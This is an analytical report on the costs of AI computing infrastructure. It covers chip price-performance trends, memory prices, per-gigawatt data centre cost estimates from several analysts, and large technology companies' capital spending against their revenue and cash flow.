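Companies do not all buy the newest chip, so the average cost of computing can be higher than the lowest available. Epoch AI measured average performance per dollar for 2023 to 2025 by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them. Its data cover 24 chips from six designers. Epoch AI weighted each calculation by the bit length of its numbers, so a 16-bit calculation counts as two 8-bit ones.

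Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or 45% in nominal dollars. In 2025 dollars, the average price of one H100-equivalent, counting only the chips, fell from about $28,000 in early 2023 to about $11,000 at the end of 2025.

Performance per dollar improved unevenly. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly kept choosing the H100, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and its successor, the GB300, accounted for about four-fifths of the spending that Epoch AI tracked. A model that assumes a smooth decline in cost per unit of performance will be wrong in most individual years, even if its long-run rate is right.

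The average also partly reflects who is buying the chips. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the margin that a company renting the chips would pay. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers more than four times as much. Epoch AI also counts chips when they are sold, before anyone has installed them.

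### Bigger systems, more than dearer chips

Pilz and colleagues report that the hardware cost of the largest AI systems nearly doubled every year. This is the most widely quoted growth rate for AI hardware costs, but it doesn't measure changes in the cost of a given amount of hardware.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" uses data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025, drawn from company announcements, news articles and existing lists. Each system had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it started. The trends are fitted to the 57 systems that ranked among the top ten when they started running.

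| Property of the leading systems | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 times | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6–2.2 |
| 16-bit performance | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |

Dividing these rates by one another recovers the three trends from the Nvidia generations:

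cost per chip: 1.9 ÷ 1.6 = 1.19, a rise of 19% a year

cost per watt: 1.9 ÷ 2.0 = 0.95, a fall of 5% a year

cost per unit of computing: 1.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.76, a fall of 24% a year

About three-quarters of the growth in hardware cost therefore came from using more chips, and the rest from paying more for each one. The cost per gigawatt fell slightly in the same data, so the 1.9-fold annual rate does not measure price inflation.

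The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. It had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of facility power. Pilz and colleagues estimate its hardware cost at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip and $23 per watt of facility power. If the trends continued, the leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. That is $22 per watt, about the same as for Colossus.

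Owners rarely disclose what they paid, and most of those who do are public bodies. Where the price was undisclosed, Pilz and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the number of chips by the latest known chip price, then by three factors: 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for the network and 0.85 for a bulk discount. They left out the building, power plants, electricity and maintenance. They applied the same factors to every system, although real discounts vary widely. One US national laboratory reportedly paid close to half price for its GPUs.

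As a result, they expect an estimate to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that range is about $2.3 billion to $21 billion. Such errors matter less for the growth rate, because estimates that are consistently 30% too high still grow at the right rate. But if large buyers' discounts shrank between 2019 and 2025, as chips became scarce, assuming a constant 15% discount would make the growth look slower than it was.

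The dataset also covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Its results agree with the Nvidia figures above, but the two sources are not fully independent because both rely partly on Epoch AI's chip prices.

### Why the cost per watt stayed flat

Price per watt depends on two rates of improvement:

price per watt = calculations per second per watt ÷ calculations per second per dollar

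Epoch AI finds that chips have become more energy-efficient and cheaper per calculation at roughly the same rate, which leaves the price per watt almost unchanged. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years and performance per dollar about every 2.5 years, which together imply that the price per watt fell by 2% a year. Epoch AI also describes the efficiency gain as roughly 40% a year, but that would mean that efficiency doubled every two years and the price per watt rose by 6% a year. The 2.7-year doubling time fits the chips in the first table better, because their efficiency improved by about 22% a year from the A100 to the GB200.

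There is a physical reason for the two rates to move together. A Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon in one package and more memory than the H100. The extra silicon and memory cost more to make and draw more power.

But production cost is only a small part of the price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, the GPU used in GB200 systems, costs about $6,400 to make. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is around 75%, so it charges about four times what the chip costs to produce. Its customers' alternatives help to explain why Nvidia didn't charge more or less per watt.

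Customers with limited electricity have good reason to pay for newer chips. With 100 megawatts of IT power, a builder could install about 70,000 H100s or 49,000 GB200 GPUs. The hardware would cost a little under $3 billion either way, but the GB200s would provide 76% more computing. A builder that has waited years for a grid connection would probably have paid more per watt for the GB200s, so Nvidia can raise its prices with each generation.

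Competition, however, pushes accelerator costs down. Google designs the TPU and buys it through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, so Google pays about 2.5 times the production cost, compared with four times for Nvidia's customers. Bernstein assumes slightly lower margins of 55% for Broadcom and 70% for Nvidia. Amazon's Trainium2 reportedly costs the company about $4,000 per chip and has two-thirds of the H100's rated performance.

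These alternatives are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia has also cut prices before. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the company was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after a reduction.

A cheaper chip does not always make the whole system much cheaper. Bernstein puts AMD's MI455X at $35,000 before memory, against $55,000 for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. But AMD's 72-GPU rack has more memory and networking equipment, so at $7.33 million it costs only $190,000 less than Nvidia's. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, costs about $22,500 with its memory, or $39,000 with its share of the rest of the system.

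Because margins are so high, the flat cost per watt depends on the market and could change. If Nvidia accepted Broadcom's 60% margin on the B200, the price would fall to about $16,000, from the $25,000 to $32,000 that Epoch AI calculates at current margins. If power became even scarcer and rivals could not make enough chips, the price per watt could rise instead.

### Memory prices in 2026

Memory was the largest threat to the flat trend in 2026. A Rubin rack uses three kinds: high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside each GPU and feeds it data; ordinary working memory (DRAM), which serves the rack's other processors; and flash storage, which keeps data when the power is off. The rack uses 20.7 terabytes of HBM, compared with 13.4 in its predecessor, and up to 54 terabytes of DRAM, compared with 17.

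Memory and storage prices rose at the same time. Flash storage cost about 11 times as much in May 2026 as at its low in April 2023. BofA puts the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at $11.26 per gigabyte in Blackwell systems and $18.40 in Rubin systems. In June 2026, Bernstein expected the version of HBM that Rubin uses to rise from $16.60 to about $53 per gigabyte by 2027, including Nvidia's mark-up. Bernstein estimated that a Rubin rack cost $9.1 million, including $3.2 million for memory and storage. At older prices, the memory and storage would have cost about $2 million.

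By October, Bernstein had cut its estimate to $7.52 million. The two breakdowns show where the $1.58 million went.

| Part of the Rubin rack | June 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, without memory | $3.96m | $3.96m | none |
| High-bandwidth memory | $1.09m | $0.70m | −$0.39m |
| DRAM | $0.80m | $0.89m | +$0.09m |
| Flash storage | $1.28m | $0.22m | −$1.06m |
| Networking | $1.27m | $1.17m | −$0.10m |
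| Cooling | $0.16m | $0.10m | −$0.06m |
| Processors, power supplies and the rest | $0.54m | $0.48m | −$0.06m |
| Total | $9.10m | $7.52m | −$1.58m |

Two-thirds of the cut came from counting less flash storage, whose price had not fallen. Bernstein reduced its estimate of the storage inside the rack from about 2.2 petabytes to 0.58 petabytes, and stopped counting another 1.2 petabytes outside it. Builders that need the external storage still have to buy it, for roughly $460,000 per rack at Bernstein's price, so a cost model of a complete data centre should count it separately.

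A quarter of the cut came from cheaper HBM. Bernstein lowered its HBM price estimate from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte before the mark-up, because reports from suppliers were weaker than it had expected. But it raised its DRAM price estimate from $14.85 to $16.45.

The June estimate put Rubin's hardware at $37 per watt of IT power, well above earlier generations. The October estimate brings it back down to $31. Bernstein warns that memory prices are volatile and that it may soon have to revise its figures again. A $10 per gigabyte change in the price of HBM changes the cost of the rack by about $230,000, or 3%. The same change in the price of DRAM changes it by $540,000, or 7%, because the rack holds more than twice as much DRAM as HBM.

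## What does a complete gigawatt cost, and why do estimates differ?

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the cost of a complete AI data centre at $30–41 billion per gigawatt of facility power, or $37–49 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Computing hardware usually makes up about two-thirds of the total. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects builders to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. Over that many gigawatts, the difference between $30 billion and $41 billion per gigawatt adds up to about $2 trillion.

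### The main estimates

Epoch AI estimates what each site costs by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. It uses the same figures regardless of which chips a site holds or when it opens, because the cost of chips per watt has barely changed. Any single site could cost much more or less than its estimate.

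Bernstein starts from the price of one rack and works out how many racks a gigawatt can power. In autumn 2025 it estimated $35 billion for a centre full of GB200 racks. In June 2026 it estimated $47.3 billion for Rubin, then cut that to $39.5 billion in October.

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, prices a campus with 200 megawatts of facility power at $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computers. He assumes the campus holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 at $4 million each, which account for $4.7 billion of the computer cost. In his March 2026 draft, he had reached the same $5.6 billion by assuming that 70% of the campus would hold GPU equipment at $40 million per megawatt. The newer calculation may therefore be more a check on the old total than a fresh estimate.

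Three other figures come from press reports. Bloomberg Intelligence modelled a one-gigawatt centre in Abilene, Texas, at $30.7 billion, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). Bank of America puts the cost at $49 million per megawatt, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). Nvidia put the cost at $50–60 billion per gigawatt on a 2025 earnings call.

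| Estimate | Date | Cost per gigawatt | Method | Power measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2025 | $44bn | Fixed cost per watt | Server power |
| Epoch AI | December 2026 | $38bn | Fixed cost per watt | IT power |
| Bernstein, GB200 | Autumn 2025 | $35bn | Rack price times number of racks, plus facility | Facility power |
| Bernstein, Rubin | June 2026 | $47.3bn | The same | Facility power |
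| Bernstein, five systems | October 2026 | $34.6–39.5bn | The same | Facility power |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, GB300 | September 2026 | $41bn | Model of a 200-megawatt campus | Facility power |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | $30.7bn | Itemised model of one site | Unclear |
| BofA | October 2026 | $49bn | Average per megawatt | Unclear, probably IT power |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $50–60bn | Statement to investors | Unclear |

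Another widely quoted figure is $47 billion, which the chairman of Foxconn, a company that assembles AI servers, gave in June 2026 (董, *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*). But he used the same rack price and number of racks as Bernstein had that month, so he was almost certainly repeating its estimate.

### Bernstein's calculation for Rubin

Bernstein assumes a PUE of 1.15, with racks using 90% of IT power and other computing equipment using the rest. Each Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts and costs $7.52 million.

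racks' share of site power: 0.90 ÷ 1.15 = 78%

racks per gigawatt: 1,000,000 kW × 0.7826 ÷ 220 kW = 3,557

hardware cost: 3,557 × $7.52 million = $26.8 billion

all-in cost: $26.8 billion + $12.7 billion = $39.5 billion

Eastmoney divides the $12.7 billion facility cost into $4.5 billion for land and buildings, $3.2 billion for power equipment, $1.8 billion for cooling and $3.2 billion for other mechanical and electrical systems.

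The result depends heavily on the PUE. At a PUE of 1.4, the same gigawatt would supply only 2,922 racks, and the total would fall by $4.8 billion to $34.7 billion if the facility cost stayed the same. This lower total can mislead, because the site would also have 18% less computing capacity.

Bernstein cut its estimate by $7.8 billion between June and October, and the lower rack price accounts for $5.5 billion of that. The other $2.3 billion came from the estimated cost of the facility, which Bernstein had put at $15 billion in June. Facility costs were rising over those months, so this part of the cut probably reflects a change in Bernstein's assumptions.

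### Why cheaper TPU systems do not make a cheaper site

A 64-chip TPU v7 system costs $2.69 million and draws 80 kilowatts, both 36% of the figures for a Rubin rack. The two therefore cost nearly the same per kilowatt, about $34,000. A gigawatt can supply 9,783 TPU systems, which cost $26.3 billion, compared with $26.8 billion for the Rubin racks. Adding the same facility cost brings the TPU site to $39.0 billion.

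The opposite happens with AMD's Helios rack. It costs only $190,000 less than a Rubin rack, but a gigawatt of Helios racks would cost $35.7 billion, nearly $4 billion less than a gigawatt of Rubin racks. Bernstein's totals imply that a Helios rack draws about 250 kilowatts, so fewer fit in a gigawatt. OpenAI's Jalapeno would cost the least of the five, at $34.6 billion per gigawatt, and the GB200 would cost $36.5 billion.

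These totals are all for one gigawatt, but the amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on the hardware. Based on the performance figures behind the earlier hardware comparison, a gigawatt provides about 2.3 million H100-equivalents with Rubin, at an all-in cost of about $17,000 each. It provides about 1.5 million with TPUs, at about $27,000 each, and 1.1 million with GB200s, at about $34,000 each. A GB200 site therefore costs $3 billion less than a Rubin site but provides about half as much computing.

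The similarity between the TPU and Rubin totals also depends on what Google pays for its chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 per TPU, the systems would cost about $17.6 billion per gigawatt and the whole site about $30 billion. Bernstein warns that Google and OpenAI disclose less than Nvidia, and that its estimates for their systems may need large changes.

### The estimates on one basis

Making the estimates comparable takes three steps. The first is to identify whether each one divides cost by IT power or by the whole site's power. ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026) describes BofA's figure as a cost per megawatt of computing capacity, which suggests IT power. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for a one-gigawatt centre more likely refers to the whole site's power.

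The second step is to convert using the estimate's own PUE. Bernstein uses 1.15 and Van Nieuwerburgh 1.2, while Epoch AI's two totals imply 1.27. The table uses 1.2 for BofA and Bloomberg Intelligence. The third step is to separate hardware cost from facility cost.

| Estimate | Hardware, per GW of facility power | Facility, per GW of facility power | All-in, per GW of facility power | All-in, per GW of IT power | Hardware share |
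|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | $20.5bn | $9.5bn | $30bn | $38bn | 68% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | $18.2bn | $12.5bn | $30.7bn | $37bn | 59% |
| Bernstein, GB200, autumn 2025 | $20.2bn | $14.8bn | $35bn | $40bn | 58% |
| Bernstein, GB200, October 2026 | $24.5bn | $12.0bn | $36.5bn | $42bn | 67% |
| Bernstein, TPU v7, October 2026 | $26.3bn | $12.7bn | $39.0bn | $45bn | 67% |
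| Bernstein, Rubin, October 2026 | $26.8bn | $12.7bn | $39.5bn | $45bn | 68% |
| BofA, October 2026 | $31.9bn | $9.0bn | $40.8bn | $49bn | 78% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, GB300, September 2026 | $28.0bn | $13.0bn | $41bn | $49bn | 68% |
| Bernstein, Rubin, June 2026 | $32.3bn | $15.0bn | $47.3bn | $54bn | 68% |

If BofA means facility power after all, its figure is $49 billion in the fourth column and about $59 billion in the fifth. If Bloomberg Intelligence means IT power, its figure drops to under $26 billion per gigawatt of facility power, well below every other estimate.

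The estimates differ mostly on the cost of computer hardware, which ranges from $18 billion to $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power, while facility cost ranges from $9 billion to $15 billion.

### What accounts for the gaps

Bloomberg Intelligence's total is low because it includes only $17.1 billion for chips and servers, or $2.9 million per rack if the site holds as many GB200s as Bernstein assumes. Its facility cost is close to Bernstein's, even though it includes a contingency reserve of $2.79 billion. The ten items that IT之家 lists add up to only $29.1 billion, which leaves $1.6 billion of the total unlabelled.

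BofA's estimate for servers is the hardest item to reconcile. It allows $31.4 million per megawatt for servers, $4.8 million for networking and about $2 million for other computing equipment. But its rack prices, $3 million for Blackwell and $6 million for Rubin, work out to only $20–25 million per megawatt of IT power. Another BofA report gives a similar total, about $50 billion per gigawatt, but attributes two-thirds of it to chips and networking instead of 78%. For neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, ServerNews reports a BofA estimate of about $57 million per megawatt.

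Memory prices explain much of the change in estimates for Rubin. Morgan Stanley put the price of a rack at $7.8 million, including $2.0 million for memory, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. In June, Bernstein dismissed a figure of about $8 million, saying it relied on outdated memory prices. By October, its own estimate was lower than Morgan Stanley's. Bernstein's October calculation gives $40.5 billion per gigawatt if it uses Morgan Stanley's rack price, so the two banks now differ by only $1 billion per gigawatt.

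Storage outside the racks, which the $39.5 billion total leaves out, would add about $1.6 billion per gigawatt at Bernstein's October prices.

On-site power could add a similar amount. At the $2,000 per kilowatt assumed earlier, a gas plant would cost $2 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $0.4 billion for a 200-megawatt campus also comes to $2 billion per gigawatt, but it covers substations, transmission upgrades and grid connections. A site that needed both a gas plant and this grid work would cost more than he estimates.

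Land matters much less. Bloomberg Intelligence allows $180 million for it, or 0.6% of the total.

Nvidia's $50–60 billion is still well above most of the range. Bernstein suggests in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that Nvidia was looking ahead to later generations of chips, which would cost more per gigawatt. That explanation has held up only partly, as Rubin, the next generation, comes to $39.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power, or $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Nvidia also benefits when investors believe that each announced gigawatt will bring in more sales. Bernstein calculated in 2025 that GPUs made up 39% of the cost of a data centre and that Nvidia's gross profit made up about 29%. But not all sellers give high figures. Broadcom and AMD had described an opportunity of roughly $15–20 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein found more consistent with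 its own estimate.

At the other extreme, *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives a range of $21–31 million per megawatt, including GPUs and servers. It puts the building and its infrastructure at $8–14 million of that, in line with other sources, which leaves $13–17 million for the computers. That is little more than half of Epoch AI's figure and would not buy enough current Nvidia racks to fill a site.

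### Checking against real projects

Few owners disclose both the cost and the capacity of a site, and those that do often disclose only the part that outside lenders pay for. For example, Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives a total investment of around $30 billion for about 2 gigawatts at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, or $15 billion per gigawatt. If that were the all-in cost, it would be half the lowest estimates.

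The $30 billion almost certainly excludes the computers. It matches what the joint venture behind the site has raised: $27 billion of debt, plus about $3 billion of equity, judging by the $2.5 billion that the investment firm Blue Owl paid for an 80% stake. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that builders generally buy computing equipment with their own money and use outside debt for buildings and power. If the $30 billion covers only the facility, Hyperion costs slightly more per gigawatt than Bernstein's estimate of $12.7 billion. Some of the difference may be interest, since the debt costs nearly $1.8 billion a year and Meta's lease does not begin until 2029. Filling the site with Rubin racks would cost another $54 billion at Bernstein's October prices.

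The figure for Hyperion has since grown to more than $50 billion of announced investment, according to *America's Next Great Buildout* (Barber, 2026). The new figure could include extra buildings, some of the computers or both, so it cannot serve as a cost per gigawatt.

The sites that developers are building for Anthropic are a better test. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists the debt raised and the IT power for five of them.

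| Site | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.20bn | $8.5m |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.73bn | $8.4m |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.30bn | $7.7m |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.25bn | $13.3m |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.70bn | $13.3m |
| All five | 1,428 MW | $15.18bn | $10.6m |

Debt covers only part of the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the usual share for such assets at 70–80%, and Hyperion's was 90%. Applying a range of 70–90% to the average for the five sites gives a facility cost of $12–15 million per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's $12 million and Bernstein's $14.6 million both fall within that range. The wide variation between sites may come from different shares of debt as well as different costs.

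Anthropic's computers have separate financing. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease. The systems cost $24 billion per gigawatt of IT power if they fill all 1.43 gigawatts at the five sites, or $34.5 billion if they need only 1 gigawatt. Adding the cost of the facility, assuming it is 80% debt-financed, brings the total to between $37 billion and $48 billion per gigawatt of IT power, nearly the same range as the published estimates. The total would be higher if the company buying the TPUs also used equity.

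Neither Stargate Abilene nor xAI's Colossus can be used to test the cost estimates yet. Epoch AI's six sources put each Abilene building at between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power, and Epoch settled on 147. Even if the cost of a building were known exactly, its cost per watt would therefore be uncertain by more than a third. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure is for a hypothetical centre in the same city. For Colossus, Pilz and colleagues estimated the $7 billion hardware cost from chip prices, so their figure relies on the same kind of assumptions that a test would have to check.

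### Alphabet's split between servers and buildings

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking and 35% on data centres, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. The 65% hardware share is close to the 67% in Bernstein's TPU estimate, further from the 58% that results from Epoch AI's lower TPU price, and well below BofA's 78%.

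Applying Alphabet's quarterly split of 65% hardware and 35% facilities to Bernstein's facility cost of $12.7 billion implies $23.6 billion of hardware and an all-in cost of $36.3 billion per gigawatt of facility power. But Alphabet's quarterly spending covers sites at different stages. The company pays for buildings before it fills them, and its capex had more than doubled in a year, so the quarter probably includes many buildings whose servers will come later, which would put a finished site's hardware share above 65%. Replacement servers for older buildings and purchases for Google's ordinary cloud and search services have the opposite effect, because they raise the quarterly hardware share. The split is mainly evidence against very high or very low hardware shares.

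### The all-in cost from 2020 to 2025

All the estimates above date from 2025 or later. For earlier years, the best available approach is to add the hardware cost of each Nvidia generation to JLL's average facility cost, treating JLL's megawatts as IT power. The 2025 row includes the premium for liquid cooling. Costs are per gigawatt of IT power, except in the last column.

| Year and chip | Hardware | Facility | All-in | All-in per H100-equivalent |
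|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, A100 | $32.0–37.7bn | $7.7bn | $40–45bn | $102,000–117,000 |
| 2023, H100 | $29.4bn | $9.3bn | $39bn | $55,000 |
| 2025, GB200 | $28.2bn | $11.6bn | $40bn | $32,000 |

The total cost per gigawatt stayed at about $40 billion, which was a fall of 20–30% after inflation. Facility cost rose by about half, including the switch to liquid cooling, while hardware became slightly cheaper per watt, so hardware's share of the total fell from over 80% to about 70%. The cost per unit of computing fell much faster, by about 70% in nominal dollars, or 21–23% a year.

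The 2025 figure has some independent support. On the same basis, Bernstein's estimate from that year comes to $40 billion and Epoch AI's to just under $39 billion. However, Bernstein's total combines cheaper racks with a more expensive facility. Its 2025 rack price plus the facility cost in the table would give only $35 billion.

The 2023 figure uses well-documented H100 prices, but nobody appears to have checked it against the cost of a complete site. The evidence for 2020 is weaker, consisting of one list price for an eight-GPU server, an assumed bulk discount and an average cost for ordinary air-cooled buildings. Depending on the discount, the cost per gigawatt either fell by 12% from 2020 to 2025 or did not change. Buyers also installed most A100s in ordinary data centres, so a gigawatt of A100s is hypothetical.

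Records of total spending cannot fill the gap. BofA estimated worldwide data centre capex at $215 billion for 2023, including $160 billion for computing equipment, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI adoption to accelerate growth in the $215 billion Data Center market*. BofA's October 2026 report put the 2022 market higher, at $275 billion, so the two reports must define the market differently. BofA's estimates of cost per megawatt are no more useful for finding a trend. *Global data center spending to top $500 bln in 2025* gives BofA's 2025 estimate for AI-optimised designs as $52 million per megawatt. The estimate BofA gave in 2026 was slightly lower, at $49 million, even though the price of Nvidia's racks had risen sharply.

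## How fast did the builders' spending grow, compared with their own revenue?

The five main builders quadrupled their annual spending on long-lived assets (capex), from $95 billion in 2020 to $381 billion in 2025, while their revenue doubled. Capex rose from 11% of revenue to 23% over that period, and all of that increase came after 2023.

The table shows capex and revenue in billions of dollars, with capex as a share of revenue in brackets. The figures come from the companies' annual reports and results, including Amazon (2026) and Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025*. Alphabet's figures come from edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*, which compiles the company's filings.

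| Year | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Oracle | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15 / 143 (11%) | 22 / 183 (12%) | 40 / 386 (10%) | 16 / 86 (18%) | 2 / 39 (4%) | 95 / 837 (11%) |
| 2021 | 21 / 168 (12%) | 25 / 258 (10%) | 61 / 470 (13%) | 19 / 118 (16%) | 2 / 40 (5%) | 128 / 1,054 (12%) |
| 2022 | 24 / 198 (12%) | 31 / 283 (11%) | 64 / 514 (12%) | 32 / 117 (27%) | 5 / 42 (11%) | 156 / 1,154 (13%) |
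| 2023 | 28 / 212 (13%) | 32 / 307 (10%) | 53 / 575 (9%) | 28 / 135 (21%) | 9 / 50 (17%) | 150 / 1,279 (12%) |
| 2024 | 44 / 245 (18%) | 53 / 350 (15%) | 83 / 638 (13%) | 39 / 165 (24%) | 7 / 53 (13%) | 226 / 1,451 (16%) |
| 2025 | 65 / 282 (23%) | 91 / 403 (23%) | 132 / 717 (18%) | 72 / 201 (36%) | 21 / 57 (37%) | 381 / 1,660 (23%) |

The builders' capex grew by 32% a year over the whole period and by 60% a year from 2023 to 2025. Their revenue grew by about 14% a year over both periods. Total capex fell in 2023, mainly because Amazon cut its spending by $11 billion, so growth rates measured from that year look especially high.

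The 2025 row understates calendar-year spending because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, puts the five companies' capex for 2025 at $448 billion. Much of the difference comes from Microsoft, which spent $118 billion in calendar 2025 if finance leases are included, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Meta's capex was 36% of its revenue in 2025. The same article gives 44%, but it seems to divide 2025 capex by 2024 revenue.

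### Spending in 2026

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald, who writes Platformonomics. They forecast spending $720–740 billion in the full year, compared with $416 billion in 2025 on the same basis. To reach that total, they would have to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter.

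Oracle is smaller but spends a far larger share of its revenue on capex. Oracle (2026) reports revenue of $67.4 billion for the year to May 2026, and its cash flow figures imply capex of $55.7 billion, or 83% of revenue. Oracle plans to spend about $70 billion the following year, according to Parameter, a financial news site.

Some of the increase in spending in 2026 is due to higher prices. Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion in July. Fitzgerald quotes the company blaming the cost of memory, so the extra $20 billion buys little or no additional computing.

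### What the totals include and leave out

Amazon's total includes warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $96.5 billion of capex in 2025, or 72% of the total. Most of the remaining $38 billion is unrelated to data centres, but it includes some servers that run the shops, because Amazon divides its computing infrastructure between segments by use. The $220 billion planned for 2026 also covers robots, chips and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

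Amazon reports both capex and revenue for its cloud business, AWS, and these figures give a better measure of spending relative to revenue than those for the whole company. AWS capex was 75% of AWS revenue in 2025, compared with 18% for all of Amazon. In the second quarter of 2026 AWS spent $48.6 billion on capex, about 15% more than its revenue for the quarter.

The totals also cover ordinary cloud computing and the builders' own products. Alphabet's servers run Search and YouTube as well as AI models, and the company does not say how much it spends on each.

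Leases are harder to compare because the companies count them differently. Under a finance lease, a company gets the use of a building or server now and pays for it over most of the asset's life, much like buying it on credit. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft counts new finance leases as capex when they begin, Meta counts only the repayments, and Alphabet and Oracle count neither. The table above uses cash purchases, plus lease repayments for Meta, so it omits $29 billion of assets that Microsoft acquired through finance leases in calendar 2025.

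An accounting change has since made Microsoft's capex look smaller. A lease that covers most of an asset's life is a finance lease, while a shorter one is usually an operating lease, which companies leave out of capex. In mid-2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, so more of its leases became operating leases. This lowered its capex guidance from $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing what Microsoft planned to use. Microsoft later cut the guidance to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

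Jointly owned projects can also keep spending out of the capex totals. Meta owns 20% of the ventures building Hyperion and a campus in Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease both sites. Its share of the cost is about $8 billion. The other investors' $33 billion will not count as Meta's capex, and Meta will instead record rent for its use of the sites.

Customers sometimes buy the chips too. Oracle's large AI contracts include $75 billion of hardware that customers either pay for in advance or supply themselves. Hardware that a customer owns does not count as Oracle's capex, even though it sits in Oracle's data centres.

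Finally, the totals leave out AI developers that build for themselves, such as xAI, and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, even when they build capacity for Microsoft to rent. The five companies' total overstates their own AI spending but excludes part of the wider industry's.

### How much of the capex is for AI

No builder discloses how much of its capex goes to AI, so every figure for that share is an estimate. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* puts it at roughly 75%, or $450 billion of $600 billion, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026), an analysis of AI companies' disclosures, starts from $690 billion and subtracts an allowance for replacing ordinary cloud equipment, for networking and for growth in other work. That leaves $400–500 billion, or 58–72%, but the size of the allowance is a judgement.

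The companies' spending before the boom gives a rough check on AI's share of capex. If ordinary capex had stayed at its 2023 level of $150 billion, AI would account for 61% of the 2025 total. If ordinary capex had instead stayed at its 2020–2023 average of 12% of revenue, the AI share would be 47%. For 2026, the same two assumptions give an AI share of 71–81%, using total capex of $800 billion and revenue growth of 14%. These shares may be too low, because the 2020–2023 figures already include some AI hardware and Amazon's large warehouse expansion during the pandemic.

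FactSet (2026), a financial-data company, estimates that processors and servers will make up about 60% of these companies' capex in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022. This differs from the share spent on AI, because it includes ordinary servers and leaves out the buildings and power equipment that AI servers need.

### Capex overtook cash flow

Until recently the builders paid for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. In calendar 2025, capex equalled 72% of operating cash flow for the four largest builders, according to Platformonomics. Companies use the remainder, called free cash flow, for dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions.

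Epoch AI took quarterly operating cash flow and cash capex from the filings of all five companies and fitted an exponential trend to each, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. Capex therefore grew by 38% a year relative to cash flow:

1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38

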